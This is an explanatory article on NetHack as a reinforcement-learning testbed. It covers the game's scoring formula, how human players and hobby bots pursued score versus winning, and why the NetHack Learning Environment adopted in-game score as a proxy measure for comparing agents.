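# NetHack as a testbed: in-game score and winning the game

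## NetHack, what winning it means, and how the score is counted

NetHack is a single-player computer game about exploring a dungeon. Mike Stephenson released the first version in 1987 by merging several variants of an older game, Hack, and a team of volunteers maintains it today. The player guides one character down through the dungeon, fighting monsters and gathering equipment, to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom. The player wins by carrying the Amulet back up and offering it to the character's god. Players call this ascension, because the character becomes a demigod.

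The game also awards points, mostly for killing monsters, picking up gold and reaching new depths. A player can score many points without getting near the Amulet, and some experts win with as few points as the rules allow. In 2020 AI researchers began using NetHack to test programs that learn by trial and error. No program could win, so the researchers compared programs by points. It therefore mattered whether more points meant more progress towards winning, which depends a good deal on how the game counts them.

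*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced NLE, the software through which most of these programs play. NLE runs NetHack 3.6.6, released in March 2020, with its rules unchanged. The game's volunteer developers, the NetHack DevTeam (2026), released version 5.0.0 on May 2, 2026, but NLE scores still follow the 3.6 rules, which differ in one important way from those of the version before 3.6.

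### A new dungeon every time

Nothing in the dungeon moves until the player presses a key, so the player can take as long as they like over each step. The screen shows a map made of keyboard characters: an @ for the hero, letters for monsters, and a > for a staircase down. Status lines below the map give the character's hit points (how much more damage it can take before dying), hunger, gold, and two levels that newcomers tend to confuse. The first is the dungeon level, which NetHackWiki, the players' online encyclopedia, defines in its article *Dungeon level* as the number of levels below the surface, so level 1 is the top and the number grows on the way down. The second is the experience level, which measures the character's strength and rises with experience points, earned mainly from kills. A higher experience level makes the character better at fighting and more likely to survive.

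Each game starts in a newly generated dungeon. The broad order of places stays the same, but chance determines where the Oracle (a character who sells advice) lives, where side branches such as the Gnomish Mines leave the main route, and what each level contains, so memorising a route is useless. Küttler and colleagues chose NetHack partly because a program that does well in many different dungeons must have learned something general about how the game works.

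Much of the game is hidden from the player at first. The map fills in only as the character explores. Potions, scrolls and wands first appear under vague descriptions, such as "smoky potion", and the player has to work out what they do. Drinking the potion is one way to find out, but NetHackWiki describes safer ones, such as watching a monster use the same item or using a shopkeeper's price as a clue.

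NetHack has over 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster, which interact under complex rules. Küttler and colleagues take an example from a player's video. Deep in the dungeon, the hero has to get past Medusa, who lives on an island. The water around it rusts metal weapons and wipes the writing off scrolls, and a kraken in it can drown the hero. A can of grease protects metal from rust, waterproofs a bag, and keeps the kraken from gripping the hero's armour. If the can is cursed, though, the grease gets on the hero's hands and the weapon slips out of them, so a towel is useful. The hero could instead freeze the water by magic and walk across. Medusa's gaze kills instantly, so the hero should cover their eyes, which the towel can also do, or show her her reflection in a mirror. Hardly anyone discovers all this alone. Most players rely on the encyclopedia and other guides written by players.

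Death in NetHack is permanent, so one careless keystroke can end a game that took days to play. The next game starts on level 1 with a new character in a newly generated dungeon.

The game's difficulty depends partly on the character's role. The official guidebook, *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace* (Raymond and Stephenson, 2026), describes thirteen roles, which set a character's starting abilities and equipment. Valkyries are strong, stealthy and used to the cold. Samurai carry two very sharp swords. Tourists start with a lot of gold, some maps and an expensive camera, but they fight badly. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), an account of a competition for NetHack-playing programs, lists Barbarians, Monks, Samurai and Valkyries among the easy roles and Healers, Rogues, Tourists and Wizards among the hard ones. A character also has a race,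 a gender and an alignment (lawful, neutral or chaotic). The alignment determines which god the character serves, and at the end of the game it affects both the win condition and the score.

### What it takes to win

The Amulet lies in Moloch's Sanctum, the deepest level of the dungeon, which varies from level 45 to level 53 between games, according to NetHackWiki. To get in, the character must complete a quest specific to its role and collect a special bell, candelabrum and book. It must then carry the Amulet back to the top of the dungeon. Leaving the dungeon with the Amulet leads to five more levels, the four Elemental Planes and the Astral Plane, which are among the most dangerous in the game.

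On the Astral Plane, the character must find the altar of its own god and offer the Amulet there. Offering it at another god's altar does not win. In the 3.6.6 source code, such a game ends as an escape from the dungeon with the remark "in celestial disgrace". A character can also escape much earlier by walking out of the entrance on level 1, which also ends the game without a win.

The developers have described the game's purpose in different ways. Raymond and Stephenson tell the player to grab as much treasure as possible, retrieve the Amulet and get out alive, so collecting treasure and winning are parts of one goal. The manual page for the 3.6 series, available as Arch Linux's *NETHACK(6)*, separates them by describing winning as getting the Amulet out, "as opposed to merely playing to beat other people's high scores". It adds, "Few people achieve this; most never do."

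Winning also takes a long time. Küttler and colleagues estimate that a successful game takes an expert tens of thousands of turns, and that the average successful game takes hundreds of thousands, spread over several days of play. They estimate that this is ten to a hundred times longer than an episode of StarCraft or Dota 2, which AI researchers have also used as tests. A program's game is measured in steps, and a step in NLE is one keystroke. Throwing a dagger takes three steps: one for the command, one to pick the dagger, and one for the direction. Hambro and colleagues say a winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

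The best human players win regularly. Küttler and colleagues report that, as of October 2020, the longest winning streak on the 3.6 series at alt.org, a public NetHack server, was 61 games. Those players could choose their roles, which helps. Still, if a skilled player lost even one game in ten to bad luck, the chance of winning 61 in a row would be 0.9⁶¹, or about 1 in 600, so luck can't be the main obstacle. Most players lack knowledge of the rules and the patience to apply it for days without a fatal mistake.

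### Agents, rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, which training adjusts so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one complete run, which in NetHack is one game, from the first turn to death, escape or ascension.

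Training aims to make the total reward over an episode as large as possible, usually with later rewards shrunk a little:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. The natural reward for NetHack would be 1 for ascending and 0 for everything else, but an agent that never ascends would then get 0 in every game and have nothing to learn from. Discounting makes this worse. Even with $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 100,000 steps after the start of the game is multiplied by less than $10^{-43}$ when valued from the start.

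Researchers therefore look for a proxy, a quantity they measure or reward in place of the goal they care about. A useful proxy has to change early and often, and in the right direction. The in-game score meets the first requirement, since it starts to rise with the first kill or the first piece of gold, and Küttler and colleagues recommended it as the measure for comparing agents. Whether it also moves in the right direction depends on the formula.

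### The formula

The program keeps most of the score in a single counter. Whenever the character earns experience points, the program adds four times that number to the counter. The line of code that does this is in NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/exper.c*, a copy of the relevant file from the previous major version. The same line can also add points to the score without making the character stronger, such as the 10 points for identifying a potion by drinking it.

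The table gives the sums for version 3.6, following NetHackWiki and the source code.

| What the player does | Points | When they count |
|---|---|---|
| Kills a monster | 4 per experience point | At once |
| Identifies a wand, potion or scroll by using it | 10 each | At once |
| Buys a first minor consultation from the Oracle | 21, or 9 if a major one came earlier | At once |
| Buys a first major consultation from the Oracle | 210 + 21 × experience level, or 90 + 9 × experience level if a minor one came earlier | At once |
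| Reads a first novel | 80 | At once |
| Oils a squeaky floorboard | 9 | At once |
| Eats a tripe ration (most characters), or drinks foul water from a sink | 4 | At once |
| Holds more gold than at the start | 1 per extra piece | In the running score; death removes a tenth |
| Reaches a new greatest depth | 50 per level below the first | In the running score |
| Goes deeper than level 20 | 1,000 more per level, up to 10,000 | In the running score |
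| Ascends with the original alignment | Everything so far × 2, or × 1.5 after a conversion and a switch back | At the end |
| Escapes or ascends carrying valuables | The price of gems and amulets; 2.5 times the price of artifacts | At the end |
| Escapes or ascends with pets alongside | The pets' current hit points | At the end |

Two equations hold nearly all of this. While the game is going on,

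$$S_{\text{running}} = 4X + B + G + 50\,(D-1) + 1000 \cdot \min\bigl(10,\ \max(0,\ D-20)\bigr)$$

where $X$ is the number of experience points earned, $B$ the sum of the small bonuses, $G$ the gold gained since the start (never less than zero) and $D$ the greatest dungeon level reached. When the game ends,

$$S_{\text{final}} = m\,(S_{\text{running}} - p) + V$$

where $p$ is a tenth of $G$ if the character died and zero otherwise. The multiplier $m$ is 1 for every game that doesn't end in ascension. $V$ is the value of items and pets, and it is zero unless the character gets out alive.

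$D$ is the greatest depth reached, so climbing back up does not lower the score. $G$ excludes starting gold, so a Tourist gets no points for the large sum they begin with.

Published lists blur the difference between the running score and the final score. NetHackWiki lists gold and depth among the sums that the game adds at the end, and the end-of-game routine in the 3.6.6 code does add them there. The status line can also show a score during play, which a separate routine computes. In a copy of this routine from version 3.3, which DragonFly BSD (1996) also hosts, the displayed score already includes net gold, 50 points per level and the bonus for passing level 20. These terms match the ones in the 3.6.6 end-of-game routine. The displayed score therefore rises by 50 when the player first reaches a new depth. It leaves out only the death penalty, the multiplier, the items and the pets, which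 the game counts at the end.

When a game ends in death, the final score is the running score minus a tenth of the gold. The manual page mentions a 10% penalty for getting killed without limiting it to gold, but the code applies it only to gold. Raymond and Stephenson also describe it that way, and explain the missing gold as a finder's fee for whoever comes across the corpse. Dying ends the chance to earn more points but takes away few of those already earned. For example, a character with 5,000 points from fighting and 500 from gold loses 50 points by dying.

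The multiplier $m$ differs between versions. *Calculation of player's score in NetHack 3.4* (O'Donnell, 2003) lists a doubling for every ascension. In 3.6, the doubling applies only to a character that has kept its original alignment throughout. A character that has converted to another alignment, then uses a magic helmet to switch back before offering the Amulet, gets a multiplier of 1.5. A character that offers the Amulet under its new alignment still wins, but $m$ stays at 1.

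### What the prices favour

Under the scoring formula, each new dungeon level down to level 20 is worth 50 points, the same as 12.5 experience points or 50 pieces of gold. In the 3.4.3 code, nearly any monster whose own level is above 8 gives a bonus of 50 experience points on top of its ordinary value. Killing one is therefore worth at least 200 points, as much as descending four levels at the 50-point rate. Each new dungeon level from 21 to 30 is worth 1,050 points. After that the rate falls back to 50, even though the Amulet may still be more than 20 levels further down.

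Consider two characters, neither of whom has collected any gold or small bonuses. The first never goes below level 4 but fights steadily and earns 1,250 experience points:

$$4 \times 1250 + 50 \times 3 = 5150$$

The second avoids fights and dives to level 20, picking up only 50 experience points on the way:

$$4 \times 50 + 50 \times 19 = 1150$$

The first character has explored 4 of roughly 50 levels but scores about four and a half times as much as the second, which has gone 16 levels deeper.

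The diver is not necessarily playing better. With 50 experience points it has reached only experience level 3, and most monsters on dungeon level 20 can kill a character that weak in a few turns. The fighter is at experience level 7 and may be in a stronger position to attempt the rest of the game. Neither is close to winning. To win, a character has to become strong and also descend, but the formula adds strength and depth together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Down to dungeon level 20, it awards so few points for depth that a player who wants points has little reason to risk descending.

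If the diver somehow survives to level 30, its score becomes 200 + 1,450 + 10,000 = 11,650, more than twice the fighter's. The fighter would need 2,875 experience points to match that from the first four levels. So the formula undervalues depth in the upper part of the dungeon, where weak players spend their whole game, but not at level 30.

NetHack treats a character as a beginner until the main counter reaches 2,000 points, or 1,000 for a Wizard, and gives beginners less information when they try out an unfamiliar item. Depth and gold aren't added to the counter until the game is over, so the diver on level 20, with 200 points, still counts as a beginner, while the fighter on level 4, with 5,000, does not.

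### What winners score

The formula also fixes the lowest score with which anyone can win. Every winner must reach the Sanctum, which is never shallower than level 45. Depth alone then gives

$$50 \times 44 + 10{,}000 = 12{,}200$$

A player gets the minimum score for ascending by killing nothing, identifying nothing through use, dropping all gold and valuables before the offering, leaving pets out of reach, and ascending under a changed alignment so that no multiplier applies. With the Sanctum at level 53, this minimum is 12,600. In version 3.4.3, where every ascension doubled the score, the minimum was 24,400.

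The fighter from the first example could score more than 12,200, which is higher than the score of a minimal win, without ever leaving the top four levels. It would need 3,013 experience points. Earning them would take patience and mean killing a lot of monsters, but the rules allow it.

In a sample of 20,000 winning games by people on alt.org, Hambro and colleagues found a mean score of 6.98 million points, about 570 times the minimum. Küttler and colleagues report that winning scores for NetHack 3.6 on the same server range from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. A few very high scores pull the mean up, so the typical winner may well have scored less. There is also no limit on gold. NetHackWiki records one tournament player who used a bug to duplicate gold and won with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points, the largest number the program could store.

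Depth supplies at most 25,200 points after doubling, with the Sanctum at its deepest, which is under 0.4% of the winners' mean score of 6.98 million. The rest has to come from kills, gold, possessions and the small bonuses, most of which are also doubled. If the rest came entirely from kills, a winner with the average score would have earned roughly 870,000 experience points, compared with 1,250 for the fighter on level 4.

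Hambro and colleagues cite the gap between the minimum and the mean as evidence that a high score generally goes with good play, while granting that score doesn't directly measure progress towards ascension. The evidence is convincing for people who are trying to win, because surviving the whole dungeon means fighting and collecting for hundreds of thousands of turns, which also earns points. It is much weaker for players who die early. All 20,000 games in the sample ended in victory, so they can't show whether a character that dies with 5,000 points got closer to the Amulet than one that dies with 1,000. Those two scores are 0.07% and 0.01% of the average winner's score.

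## Score and victory among human players and early bots, 1987–2019

Experienced players have long treated winning and scoring as separate goals. Some try to win with as few points as possible, while others collect points for their own sake, often by spending hours repeating one action that earns them. Tournaments give prizes for both.

### Winning with as few points as possible

To win with a low score, a player must complete the game while avoiding nearly everything that earns points. NetHackWiki calls the minimum-score win one of the more difficult challenges that players set themselves, and says low-scoring wins generally bring more prestige. Its instructions can be summarized in five steps.

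1. Kill nothing. Gnomish Healers and elven Wizards suit this best because of the equipment they start with.
2. Get stronger without fighting. A potion of gain level takes the character to experience level 2. After that it can risk meeting succubi and incubi, demons that seduce the character and may raise or drain a level. The player stays away from the Oracle, whose advice also brings experience but adds to the score.
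3. Identify items without earning points for it. Where shop prices and watching monsters aren't enough, a spell of identify settles the rest. The rules have some odd exceptions. For example, a player who zaps an unknown wand of polymorph at their own character identifies it and gets no points.
4. From version 3.6 on, change alignment before the offering to avoid the multiplier, either by converting earlier or by putting on a helm of opposite alignment at the last moment.
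5. Drop all valuables, leave any pets out of reach, and offer the Amulet.

In November 2007, a player called theta won a tournament game with a low score of 25,360 points. In *Theta's Devnull Low Scoring Ascension*, a discussion among players, HanClinto (2007) was astonished and tried to work out where the points came from. Halving the total to undo version 3.4.3's automatic doubling leaves 12,680 points. Another player found in the tournament's records that theta's deepest level was 49, which accounts for 12,400 of them. Theta therefore earned only 280 points from everything else in 39,701 turns. According to NetHackWiki, a player called Yeti reached the minimum for version 3.4.3, 24,400 points, in 2014.

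Yeti won with about 0.35% of the average winner's score on alt.org. Yeti had to fetch the same Amulet and carry it to the same altar as other winners, but with less freedom to fight and try out items on the way. A low score among winners can therefore be a sign of greater skill.

### Farming points

The formula sets no upper limit on kills or gold, so a patient player can keep collecting both, which players call farming. In pudding farming, the character hits a black pudding with an iron weapon to split it in two, which creates an endless supply of puddings to kill. NetHackWiki's *Bot* describes a short script that pudding farmers use to automate the repetitive parts. In the annual /dev/null/nethack tournament in 2003, a player called eit_brad repeatedly pasted the same list of commands into the game window. The score eventually overflowed its 32-bit variable, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647,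 about 300 times the average winner's score.

At the time, the tournament's most important trophy was for the highest score. According to NetHackWiki's */dev/null/nethack tournament*, the organisers replaced it with Best of 13 in 2004. The article doesn't link the change to eit_brad, but a high-score trophy means little once a pasted list of keystrokes can bring the score to its maximum.

The gold-duplication bug produced still larger scores. It arose because version 3.4.3 stored a monster's gold as a number in the monster's record, but stored gold on the floor or in a container as an object. TASVideos, a site for speedruns made with software tools, explains how players exploited the difference. Turning a monster to stone creates a statue with the monster's gold inside it as an object. For some monsters, such as former pets, the game also keeps the original record, which still includes the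 gold. Breaking the statue releases the gold only once, but casting the spell "stone to flesh" revives the monster with both the object and the number, which doubles its gold. The monster then has to drop the object and pick it up again to merge the two. Each repetition doubles the amount, and 53 doublings turn 1,000 gold pieces into about nine quintillion.

A player called Berry used this bug to win with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points. NetHackWiki's *Notable players* credits Berry with reaching that maximum in thirteen consecutive wins in the 2012 /dev/null tournament, using every role. Such a streak takes exceptional skill, but the score doesn't measure that skill, because anyone who can exploit the bug and survive to the end can reach the same maximum.

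The bug list on the official NetHack site marks the gold bug as fixed, but players keep finding others. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker (2026) describes reaching the top of a leaderboard for version 5.0 by duplicating items with the help of an AI model.

### What players ranked instead

Players who wanted a fairer ranking began to count wins. NetHackWiki's *Z-score* presents one such measure as an alternative to score, which it calls an unreliable measure of ability. A player's first win with a role is worth 1 point, the second with the same role 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. With $n_r$ wins in role $r$, the total is

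$$Z = \sum_{r}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n_r}\right)$$

One win with each of the thirteen roles gives a Z-score of 13, while thirteen wins with a Valkyrie give only 3.18. Farming points doesn't raise the Z-score, because a win counts the same whatever its in-game score.

The Z-score ignores defeats, so it doesn't distinguish a player who wins every game from one who loses a hundred games for each win. It also never falls, so the player known as 78291, who won 234 games in 2007 and then stopped, was still sixth in the ranking on alt.org more than a decade later. It is no use for beginners, since anyone who has never won has a Z-score of zero.

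Tournament trophies gave credit for partial progress. The /dev/null tournament awarded the Plastic Star for completing Sokoban, a side branch of boulder-pushing puzzles; the Zinc Star for defeating Medusa; the Silver Star for taking the Amulet; and the Dilithium Star for ascending. Even the easiest of these is hard for a new player, so the stars couldn't distinguish between two characters that died on level 4. But they did mark progress through the game, and collecting gold didn't count toward them.

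Junethack, a tournament held every June since 2011, also awards trophies for winning with every role, race and alignment, and has competitions for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring wins. The rules exclude negative scores from the lowest-score competition. No term in the scoring formula can be negative, so a negative total almost certainly means that the counter has overflowed. Without this rule, a player could win the lowest-score competition by farming enough points to overflow the counter.

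The November NetHack Tournament, which succeeded the /dev/null tournament in 2018, largely replaced the game's scoring with its own. That year's rules, published by the public NetHack server Hardfought (2018), gave every win 50 points regardless of its in-game score. A pacifist win, in which the player killed nothing, earned another 50. Finishing a game with 50,000 gold pieces earned one point and finishing with 100,000 earned a second, with no points for gold beyond that. The organisers allowed farming and the use of program bugs but banned bots and abuse of the random number generator.

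### Bots that tried to win

Hobbyists were writing programs to play NetHack long before machine-learning researchers took it up. These symbolic bots played by hand-written rules and search, without a trained neural network. TAEB, the Tactical Amulet Extraction Bot, was one of the better known. According to MetaCPAN's *TAEB*, one part of the bot read the characters on the screen and another decided what to do each turn. Smith's *Planar* (2009) describes two alternatives for the deciding part, the older Behavioral and the newer Planar.

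One example rule in Moore's *TAEB::AI::Demo* is to write "Elbereth" when the character has less than half its hit points. Most monsters won't attack a character standing on a square where someone has written this name from Tolkien. TAEB was developed in the years of version 3.4.3, when the word gave very strong protection, but it still did not win. According to NetHackWiki, there was no bot capable of ascending until 2015.

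TAEB's blog also described a way to beat the game without playing well. NetHack takes its dice rolls from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Two games with the same seed and the same keystrokes are identical. In version 3.4.3, the seed was the time in seconds at which the game started. *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009), a post on the blog, described generating thousands of games at home until one had a wand of wishing on the first level, then starting a game on alt.org at exactly the second that gave the same seed. This was done by hand and was unrelated to how the bot played. The server's administrators responded by choosing seeds unpredictably. After another player showed how to work out the seed from events in the game, the administrators also made the server change it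 at intervals.

#### BotHack

BotHack was the first bot reported to win without human help. Its author, krajj7, logged its development in *BotHack*. In April 2014 the program could only run around the first level until it starved. By October it could win the game if krajj7 used NetHack's debug mode to give it overpowered equipment at the start. It could find its way through the dungeon, collect the objects needed to reach the Amulet and carry out the ending, but it couldn't yet build up a character strong enough to survive the journey.

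krajj7's bot learned to take armour from dwarves, to obtain the sword Excalibur by dipping a weapon in a fountain, and to use shop prices and other clues to narrow down the identity of unknown items. It fought cautiously and, in krajj7's words, survived by "abusing Elbereth". By late December it was reaching the Castle, deep in the dungeon, fairly regularly. Then krajj7 added pudding farming, and on January 25, 2015 the bot won. Slightly modified versions won with a Samurai and a Knight that June. The log doesn't record how many games the bot lost, so its success rate is unknown.

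Pudding farming raises the score and also strengthens the character. This helped BotHack because the bot had a strategy for the rest of the game and used the stronger character to reach the Amulet. A bot designed only to maximize its score could have kept farming.

The game version isn't in the log, but the dates point to 3.4.3. *Nethack 3.6.0 released* (2015), a MetaFilter discussion, dates the next version to December 2015, twelve years after 3.4.3 and almost eleven months after BotHack's first win. Version 3.6.0 weakened both of the bot's main tricks. Attacking with a weapon while standing on the word Elbereth now erases it, and puddings made by splitting no longer drop random items when they die.

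#### SWAGGINZZZ

The bot SWAGGINZZZ won NetHack 3.6.1 on alt.org in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers. It finished in 2,087 turns and 7 minutes 15 seconds. According to NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension*, nobody can win in under 2,000 turns, and most players take 50,000 to 100,000 turns to win for the first time.

The server now chose seeds unpredictably, but there were still only 4,294,967,296 possible seeds. In *SWAGGINZZZ*, pellsson explains that the team generated the start of the game for every seed. They used a Tourist, because Tourists begin with so many random belongings that the starting inventory and attributes are enough to identify the seed. They stored the results in a sorted table of about 100 GB, in which the program could find any seed in at most 32 lookups.

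A person then played the opening, getting the character to a fountain next to a wall. Drinking from a fountain rarely grants a wish. Walking into a wall takes no game time but uses up one random number, so the bot could bump into the wall until the next drink was certain to produce a wish. It made 90 wishes in all.

From the fountain on, the bot divided the game into phases and tried each one on a copy of the game. If the character died, the bot went back to the start of the phase, used up one random number and tried again. When an attempt succeeded, the bot repeated it in the real game. This let the team use very crude rules. In Moloch's Sanctum, the bot jumped along a fixed route without looking at anything, and retried until an attempt ended with it holding the Amulet.

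The team had originally wanted the record for the highest score as well. They calculated that about 2,000 more wishes, each for four or five dilithium crystals, would be enough. At 4,500 points a crystal, those wishes would have taken about 700 extra turns and added 36 to 45 million points, at least five times the average winner's score. The team dropped the idea because it would have wasted the server's resources.

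Version 3.6.2 replaced the random number generator with ISAAC64, which has far too many possible seeds for a table like the team's. NLE runs version 3.6.6, so bots in NLE can't use this shortcut or the older forms of Elbereth and pudding farming that BotHack used. As of 2022, researchers knew of no bot that had won on that version.

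## The NetHack Learning Environment makes score the measure, 2020

The hobbyists who wrote BotHack and SWAGGINZZZ could judge their programs by whether the programs won the game. Machine-learning researchers needed another way to compare agents, because theirs all lost and struggled even to leave the first level. In June 2020, a team from Facebook AI Research and four universities released the NetHack Learning Environment (NLE) with a set of training tasks, a baseline neural agent, and a recommendation to compare agents by in-game score.

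### NetHack behind a standard interface

NLE connects NetHack to Gym, an interface that many reinforcement learning programs already used, so researchers can attach an existing learning program to NetHack with little extra code. Gym's "reset" command starts a new game. Its "step" command sends one action to the game and returns a new observation, a reward and a flag that shows whether the game is over.

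Küttler and colleagues did not change the rules of NetHack 3.6.6. They added ways to choose the random seed and pass the game's internal state to the agent, and turned off "bones files", which let a character come across the remains of one that died in an earlier game. Campbell and Verbrugge had earlier built a Gym version of NetHack, but removed boulders, traps, locked doors and the need to identify items. Küttler and colleagues objected that this made the game much more like Rogue, its simpler predecessor. The current release of NLE, from April 2026, uses NetHack 3.6.7, according to NetHack-LE's *NetHack Learning Environment (NLE)*, the maintainers' page for the software. The example for new users on that page is still the score task.

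At each step the agent receives four things by default:

- the map, as a grid of 21 rows and 79 columns in which each square holds a code number for what is there, out of nearly 6,000 possible codes
- the character's statistics, including position, hit points, hunger, dungeon level and current score
- the message at the top of the screen
- the inventory, which a person using the ordinary text display has to ask for

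The agent can do anything a human player can. Küttler and colleagues count 93 actions in their main text and 98 in an appendix. Sixteen of these are movements, either one step or a long run in each of eight directions, and the rest are commands such as eat, pray and read. Researchers later found problems with this interface. In 2020, NLE's main attraction was its speed. On a laptop, it ran about 14,400 steps per second, compared with 900 for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and about 60 for a Minecraft environment.

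These speeds come from agents that chose actions at random. A trained agent is slower because a neural network has to choose each action, as a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Küttler and colleagues pointed out. Meta AI's release announcement, *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020), gives a training speed of hundreds of millions of steps a day on a single high-end graphics processor. At that rate a billion steps takes a few days, which a university group can afford.

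### Why memorising a route doesn't work

Küttler and colleagues wanted a new dungeon in every game because Go-Explore, then the best method for Montezuma's Revenge, relied on the game being the same every time. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are so rare that an agent taking random actions hardly ever finds one. Go-Explore gets around this in four steps.

1. Keep a list of the places the agent has reached, with the sequence of actions that led to each.
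2. Pick a place from the list and replay its sequence to get back there.
3. Explore from that place.
4. Add any new places to the list and repeat.

In NetHack, a sequence of moves that led to the stairs in one game will probably lead into a wall in the next. Another form of Go-Explore trains a policy to return to a chosen state, but an agent in NLE is very unlikely to reach exactly the same state twice. Go-Explore also needs a way to detect when two screens show roughly the same place. In Atari games it can shrink the pictures until similar ones match, but Küttler and colleagues argue that this won't work on a map made of hundreds of different symbols.

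A researcher can still make NLE repeat a dungeon by fixing the seed. Küttler and colleagues allow this in training, but they require tests on dungeons the agent has never seen. They also forbid reloading saved games and manipulating the random numbers during tests, so a program like SWAGGINZZZ wouldn't qualify.

Küttler and colleagues checked how much their own agents relied on memory by training some of them on a limited set of dungeons, then testing them on 100 others. Agents trained on few dungeons did well on those and badly on the new ones. With at least 1,000 training dungeons, the gap was narrow. They conclude that this many dungeons had too much variety to memorise.

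### Ten wins in a row, and score in the meantime

Küttler and colleagues would call NLE solved once an agent can ascend in ten games in a row, without retries, with a random role, race, alignment and gender each time. If an agent wins each game with probability $p$, independently of the others, it wins all ten with probability $p^{10}$, so an agent that wins half its games would pass about once in a thousand attempts. For an even chance of passing, an agent would have to win about 93% of its games, including those with weak roles such as the Tourist.

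Küttler and colleagues thought this goal was out of reach for machine learning "in the foreseeable future". They also thought a hand-written bot was very unlikely to meet it. Until an agent could win, they recommended comparing agents by their average score over 1,000 games. They asked researchers to report the character, the game options, the allowed actions, any action sequences scripted by hand, and the number of dungeons used in training.

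"The NetHack Learning Environment" calls the in-game score "a sensible proxy for incremental progress" because it reflects depth, kills, gold and what the agent learns about items. But the paper also notes that experts have won with low scores, and it describes training agents to maximise score as "likely insufficient" for solving the game.

These two judgements can both be true. Score could be good enough for ranking beginners but poor for training, just as a vocabulary test can rank language students even though memorising it wouldn't teach them to speak. But the score task uses score both to train agents and to rank them. If an agent finds a way to gain points without making progress, its reward and its ranking both rise.

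The case for score as a measure also rested on what goes into the formula. Küttler and colleagues did not test whether agents with higher scores were closer to winning, which would have been hard with agents that die so early. None of the four conference reviewers objected to the choice of score. They asked for more baseline algorithms, tasks that break skills into parts, and details of the computing power used.

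### The seven tasks

NLE came with seven tasks, each rewarding something different in the game. Meta AI described them as "only proxy tasks" for measuring what current models could do.

| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Staircase | 100 for reaching the stairs down, with a limit of 1,000 steps |
| Pet | 100 for reaching the stairs with the pet next to the character |
| Eat | The nutrition gained from food |
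| Gold | 1 per gold piece collected |
| Scout | 1 per map square uncovered for the first time |
| Score | The increase in the in-game score |
| Oracle | 1,000 for reaching the Oracle, who lives somewhere on levels 5 to 9 |

Every task also has a penalty of 0.001 for an action that does not advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall or moving through a menu. The reward in the score task at step $t$ is therefore

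$$r_t = (S_{t+1} - S_t) - 0.001\,w_t$$

where $S_t$ is the score before the action and $w_t$ is 1 if the action takes no game time and 0 otherwise. Over a whole game, the increases add up to the final value of the score:

$$\sum_t r_t = S_{\text{end}} - 0.001\,W$$

with $W$ the number of actions that took no time. Leaving aside discounting, an agent that maximises this reward maximises its score, apart from a tiny correction. A thousand bumps into a wall cost one point, while a single new dungeon level brings 50.

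The score in the agent's statistics is the running score, which does not include the doubling for an ascension. Offering the Amulet to win the game would therefore probably add nothing to the reward at that moment, although the agent would have received reward for kills and depth along the way.

Even the easier tasks take place in the full game, where many things can go wrong at once. Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues wrote in *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) that this made it difficult to study one research question at a time. Their toolkit, MiniHack, lets researchers build small levels out of NetHack's monsters and objects. Several people who had worked on NLE also worked on MiniHack. By default, a MiniHack level gives a reward of 1 for reaching the stairs. The *Reward Function* page of MiniHack's documentation lists a penalty of 0.01 for an action that takes no time. Relative to the main reward,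 that is a thousand times as large as the penalty in NLE's staircase task.

### The baseline agent

To show what existing methods could do, Küttler and colleagues trained a neural agent on each task. One part of its network processes the whole map, another the 9-by-9 area around the character, and a third the character's statistics. The outputs of all three parts go into an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. The agent then produces a probability for each possible action.

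The training method, IMPALA, runs many copies of the agent in parallel. The copies play games and send their experience to a central program, which adjusts the network and sends the new version back. Because the copies are always slightly out of date, the central program weights their experience according to how likely the current network is to take the same actions.

The baseline had much less information and far fewer actions than NLE offers. It received neither the messages nor the inventory, and it could only move, search, kick and eat. It had no command for picking up the Amulet or offering it on an altar, so it could not have won however long it trained. It could still learn to explore, fight by walking into monsters, and descend.

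It also trained on an altered form of the score. The training program replaced every reward $r$ with $\tanh(r/100)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. This is a common way to stop rare, very large rewards from disrupting training. Small rewards stay nearly in proportion, but large ones shrink:

| Event | Points | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a monster worth 1 experience point | 4 | 0.04 |
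| Reaching a new level, down to level 20 | 50 | 0.46 |
| Killing a monster worth 50 experience points | 200 | 0.96 |
| Reaching a new level from 21 to 30 | 1,050 | 1.00 |

In training, the 200-point kill was worth about two new levels near the top of the dungeon, rather than four as in the plain score. Each level from 21 to 30 was worth about twice as much as a level near the top, rather than 21 times as much. The second change didn't affect the baseline agents, which died long before level 21, but the first may have given them slightly more incentive to descend than the plain score would have.

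#### Random Network Distillation

Küttler and colleagues trained a second set of agents with Random Network Distillation (RND), a method that gives an agent a bonus for seeing unfamiliar things. RND had worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, and unlike Go-Explore, it does not require the agent to return to earlier states.

RND uses two extra neural networks. The first, $f$, has random settings that never change, so it turns each observation $o$ into an arbitrary but fixed set of numbers. The second, $\hat f$, learns to predict those numbers from the observations the agent meets. The bonus is the size of the prediction error:

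$$b(o) = \lVert \hat f(o) - f(o) \rVert^2$$

The second network's error is small for observations like those it has often been trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. The agent therefore has a reason to go somewhere new even when the task gives no reward for doing so, and on the way it may find the task's next reward.

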